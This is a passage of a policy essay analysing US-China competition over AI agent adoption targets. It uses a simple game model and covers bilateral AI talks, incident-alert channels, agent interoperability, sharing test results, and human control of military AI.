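If a state's failures hurt only people abroad, they don't reduce its own payoff from rushing, so it still rushes. Real failures would probably cause harm both at home and abroad. Suppose each rush causes total harm of 2. If 30% of it falls at home, the rusher loses 0.6, which is below the tipping point. Both states rush, and each ends up with 0 after losing 0.6 to its own agents and 1.4 to the other state's. If 80% falls at home, the rusher loses 1.6, so both states stage and each gets 3. The total harm from a rush is the same in both cases, but the government that chooses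 to rush bears most of it in the second.

Repetition can also help. Suppose the states face this choice every year, and each would respond to a rush by rushing from then on. A state that rushes gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so staging is the better choice if its government values next year at least half as much as this one. But each state must be able to see what the other did, and they can't learn much about that from a penetration rate that nobody has defined.

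### Do targets make a race worse?

Some American analysts already see the "AI race" as a contest over adoption. CFR reports broad agreement that the winner, if there is one, will be whoever can adopt the latest AI at scale. Donald Trump has said that the main thing in the race is beating China, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

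An adoption target could make slowing down even harder to justify, since a leader who has announced 70% must then explain a lower figure. If we count that embarrassment as a loss of 0.5, the tipping point rises from 1 to 1.5. A state that suffers 1.2 in domestic harm from failures would then rush deployment, whereas without the target it would deploy in stages. For China the embarrassment may be small, because the State Council can still choose a definition that makes the target easy to meet.

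The opposing argument is that a country that uses many agents has its own reasons to make them safe. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) come close to this view in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, where they argue that states can restrain AI for their own reasons, without demanding a concession in return. They don't discuss adoption targets, but their reasoning extends to such targets, because a country that runs more agents will itself suffer more of the failures. China's response to OpenClaw fits this argument, since its security bodies issued detailed warnings as use surged there.

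A national adoption target makes it politically harder to slow down, but it also increases the harm that failures do at home, which gives the government more reason for caution. Failures of purchasing agents mostly hurt their owners, so for these agents the second effect could well be larger in the long run, though the political embarrassment of slowing down comes sooner. When criminals use agents against foreign companies, wider use at home adds little to the government's own reasons for caution.

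A third worry is that a cautious bloc will lose markets and influence over standards. CFR notes that Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones, and that in early April the six most used models worldwide were all Chinese. If early deployment locked in customers, a state that rushed alone might get 5 and the state left behind 0, which would raise the tipping point to 2. But CFR attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to price and easy setup, so their popularity is weak evidence that caution loses customers. CFR also doubts that wide use automatically gives a country power over global standards, and sees room for the United States to lead on trusted systems. A hospital, for example, may pay more for an agent that has passed a credible test.

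### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. China seems to have seen the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as specialised risk management, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the channel did not survive the change of US administration.

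Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the agreement to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In their account, a new capability rather than either country's adoption policy revived the diplomacy.

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry described a first dialogue on AI during the same round of trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Days later, the two countries' leaders agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

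The U.S. and Chinese governments published almost the same sentences about their channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text kept "AI". Neither text defined an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The public texts therefore don't establish whether another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would lead to a call.

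On 10 November Bessent set out a fuller agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Nine days later Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen. There, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November.

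Keeping chips out of the talks seems to have protected them. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. But holding the AI dialogue within trade consultations is risky, because a dialogue run by trade officials may suffer if the current trade truce collapses. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

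### The UN, Paris and the testing institutes

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both that proposal and an idea raised at the G7 for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules separate from the bilateral talks.

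On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier, and a year would be short even if the largest AI powers agreed on the aim.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

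Countries with adoption targets don't necessarily avoid safety agreements. China has a 70% target and asks for global rules. The United States opposes such rules, although two of its agencies helped write the cautious guidance. Canada has a 60% target for AI in general, helped write the same guidance and signed the Paris Call. One explanation is that rules binding everyone would constrain the leader in advanced models most, so a country that is behind has more reason to want them. Another is that a government commits itself to little by calling for rules that nobody has drafted. Signed texts and speeches show what governments want others to believe about their aims. Outsiders would need test results, incident records or evidence that a government had delayed a deployment to learn whether it acts on those aims.

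The testing institutes may produce more of that evidence. In November 2024 governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and improve methods for testing advanced systems. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that its initial members came from a broad range of countries but not China. China's absence matters particularly for agents, because members that test them jointly have to settle practical questions, such as how many times to repeat a task and what counts as an unauthorised action. American and Chinese officials will have to do the same work again if they want to compare results.

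### Agents that meet across a border

Suppose an AI purchasing agent in Manchester has to order motors from an AI sales agent in Shenzhen. It first has to find the sales agent and check which company owns it. Each agent then has to check what the other may agree to without a human. Both companies also need logs they can match if the payment goes wrong. The two companies need compatible software to do this, but Britain and China don't need to adopt agents at the same speed.

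China is building much of its agent infrastructure at home. Its May 2026 rules promote a family of agent interoperability protocols called AIP, and platforms where developers could register an agent's identity, abilities and certificates. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source software, has launched an industry association for agent protocols, including ones for identity and authorisation. Huawei and Lenovo have joined, according to Geopolitechs, and the association plans to work with the bodies that set web and internet standards.

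Geopolitechs warns that incompatible agent systems in China and the United States could split the global AI environment. Companies would then probably use translation software between the two, which adds another source of errors. If the Manchester agent may spend only $1,000 without approval, and the translator cannot express that limit, the Shenzhen agent could treat a draft order as final. Cautious countries therefore have a reason to help write the protocols early. A standard message meaning "a human must approve this" would let a careful firm insist on approval even when its trading partner is in a hurry.

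Recognising each other's tests is harder. The Chinese rules call for mutual recognition of certificates and test results, apparently within China. Across borders, it would help if laboratories reported their measurements as well as whether an agent passed. If a Chinese laboratory finds that an agent made five unauthorised payments in 1,000 trials, a British regulator can use that number as long as it trusts the laboratory and knows the test conditions. If the laboratory reports only that the agent passed, the regulator also has to accept the Chinese limit on unauthorised payments. This agent would pass if the limit were 1% but fail if it were 0.1%. Governments that disagree about pace will often disagree about limits too, so they should start by exchanging measurements.

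### Reporting incidents to a rival

A flaw in a widely used agent is dangerous in both countries, whatever their policies. OpenClaw, for example, was popular in both China and the United States, and many installations would have had the same faults. A useful warning would identify the affected version, describe the attack and explain how to block it. The Chinese rules already propose sharing information and early warnings about the software that agents depend on, but they don't mention foreign governments.

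Sharing warnings between governments is difficult mainly because a warning about an unrepaired flaw can also help the recipient exploit it. Each government might therefore wait until a fix exists, or share the defence without the details of the flaw. A minister who is assessed on the adoption of agents may also be reluctant to tell their own cabinet about a failure, let alone a foreign government.

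An incident channel could also prevent one side from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a risk that a Chinese scholar cited by AI Safety China warns about. If a Chinese logistics company's agent overloaded an American port's booking system, an early message with logs attached might stop officials from treating it as sabotage. The logs would help support the claim that it was an accident, which a real attacker would also make.

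Sharing warnings could backfire in the two-state game. If warnings cut the domestic harm of rushing from 1.2 to 0.8, both states would switch from staging to rushing, and each state's payoff would fall from 3 to 1.2. This is a weak reason to withhold warnings, because people already using agents would still benefit and few governments are likely to be that close to switching. But it suggests that safer agents alone may not slow a race, and could speed it up.

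### Agents in the armed forces

There is little public information about how far the American and Chinese armed forces have adopted agents. China's 70% target covers civilian fields, so it is not evidence of military adoption. The countries have two political understandings about human control.

The first came in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this wasn't a formal agreement and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each side thought restraint sensible for its own reasons.

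The second came in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, Bessent described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The difference could be large. If a general orders an attack on a port and agents then choose which of 200 targets to hit, the general has kept the narrow promise but perhaps not the broad one. Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" without specifying them, and neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

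The game helps explain why nuclear weapons came first in international safety coordination. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the country that made it, so countries have a strong self-interest in being careful. Self-interest is a much weaker safeguard for agents that plan strikes abroad, because their mistakes may mainly kill foreigners and the only country to rush deployment might gain a great deal in a war.

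The two sides are unlikely to exclude AI entirely, even from their nuclear forces. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls it unrealistic to ban AI completely from nuclear command and communications. It recommends that the two countries look for red lines both can accept, and that scholars and retired officers keep talking while official talks are difficult. One possible red line would let AI help analyse a warning but never transmit a launch order.

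A promise to limit military agents, such as by requiring a human to approve each strike, is hard to check. A factory can show an auditor its agent's logs, but an army that showed its logs to a rival would also reveal its plans. Even an inspector who saw a human approve each strike would have little assurance that this would continue the next day, because engineers can change software permissions in minutes.

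Adoption deadlines can weaken a promise of human oversight without breaking it. If agents propose 600 actions an hour to one officer, the officer has six seconds for each and probably can't judge much beyond whether the screen looks normal. An army under pressure to introduce agents quickly can usually add software faster than it can train officers to supervise it. A more meaningful commitment would therefore cover how many decisions each person approves and how long they have for each, though governments may regard even those numbers as secret.

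In September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Improving crisis communications is less ambitious than limiting AI weapons, but it requires no inspections and could help after a mistake by a human or an agent.

### Which steps need agreement on pace?

American experts disagree about how much the talks should attempt. As MacCarthy and Schonander recount, the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both proposals too ambitious for now. They favour what Matt Sheehan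 of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, where each side shares its methods and decides for itself what to adopt.

| Step | Does it need agreement on pace? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of a flaw in a shared agent | No | The warning may help attackers |
| Use compatible agent identities and logs | No | Rival standards, commercial interests |
| Exchange test methods and results | No | Trust in the laboratory |
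| Accept each other's certificates | Partly, through shared risk limits | Different tolerance for failure |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | No | Checking that it happens |
| Cap how fast firms expand agents' authority | Yes | Measuring authority and enforcing the cap |

Parallel action should work best where failures mostly hurt the country that deploys the agents. American and Chinese power companies both want to avoid blackouts, so each has reason to copy a better test from the other. Parallel action should work worst where the harm falls abroad. A criminal can download an open-source model and use it against people in any country, so national self-interest may produce too little caution with these models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict them, partly because it would look like an attempt to hold China back. That is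 probably right for keeping the talks going, but cooperation on open-source models may eventually need the bargaining they want to postpone.

Chinese experts have made similarly modest proposals. The scholar cited by AI Safety China calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety tests, work on shared terms, and joint or parallel exercises. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

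An exercise would be a good start because it would test the new incident channel before anyone needs it. Officials could practise sending an alert about an invented case, such as a flaw that lets attackers control 50,000 purchasing agents in both countries. They would have to decide who receives the alert, how serious an incident must be to trigger one and which technical details to share. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments could publish answers to the first two questions there without revealing any secrets or changing China's adoption targets.
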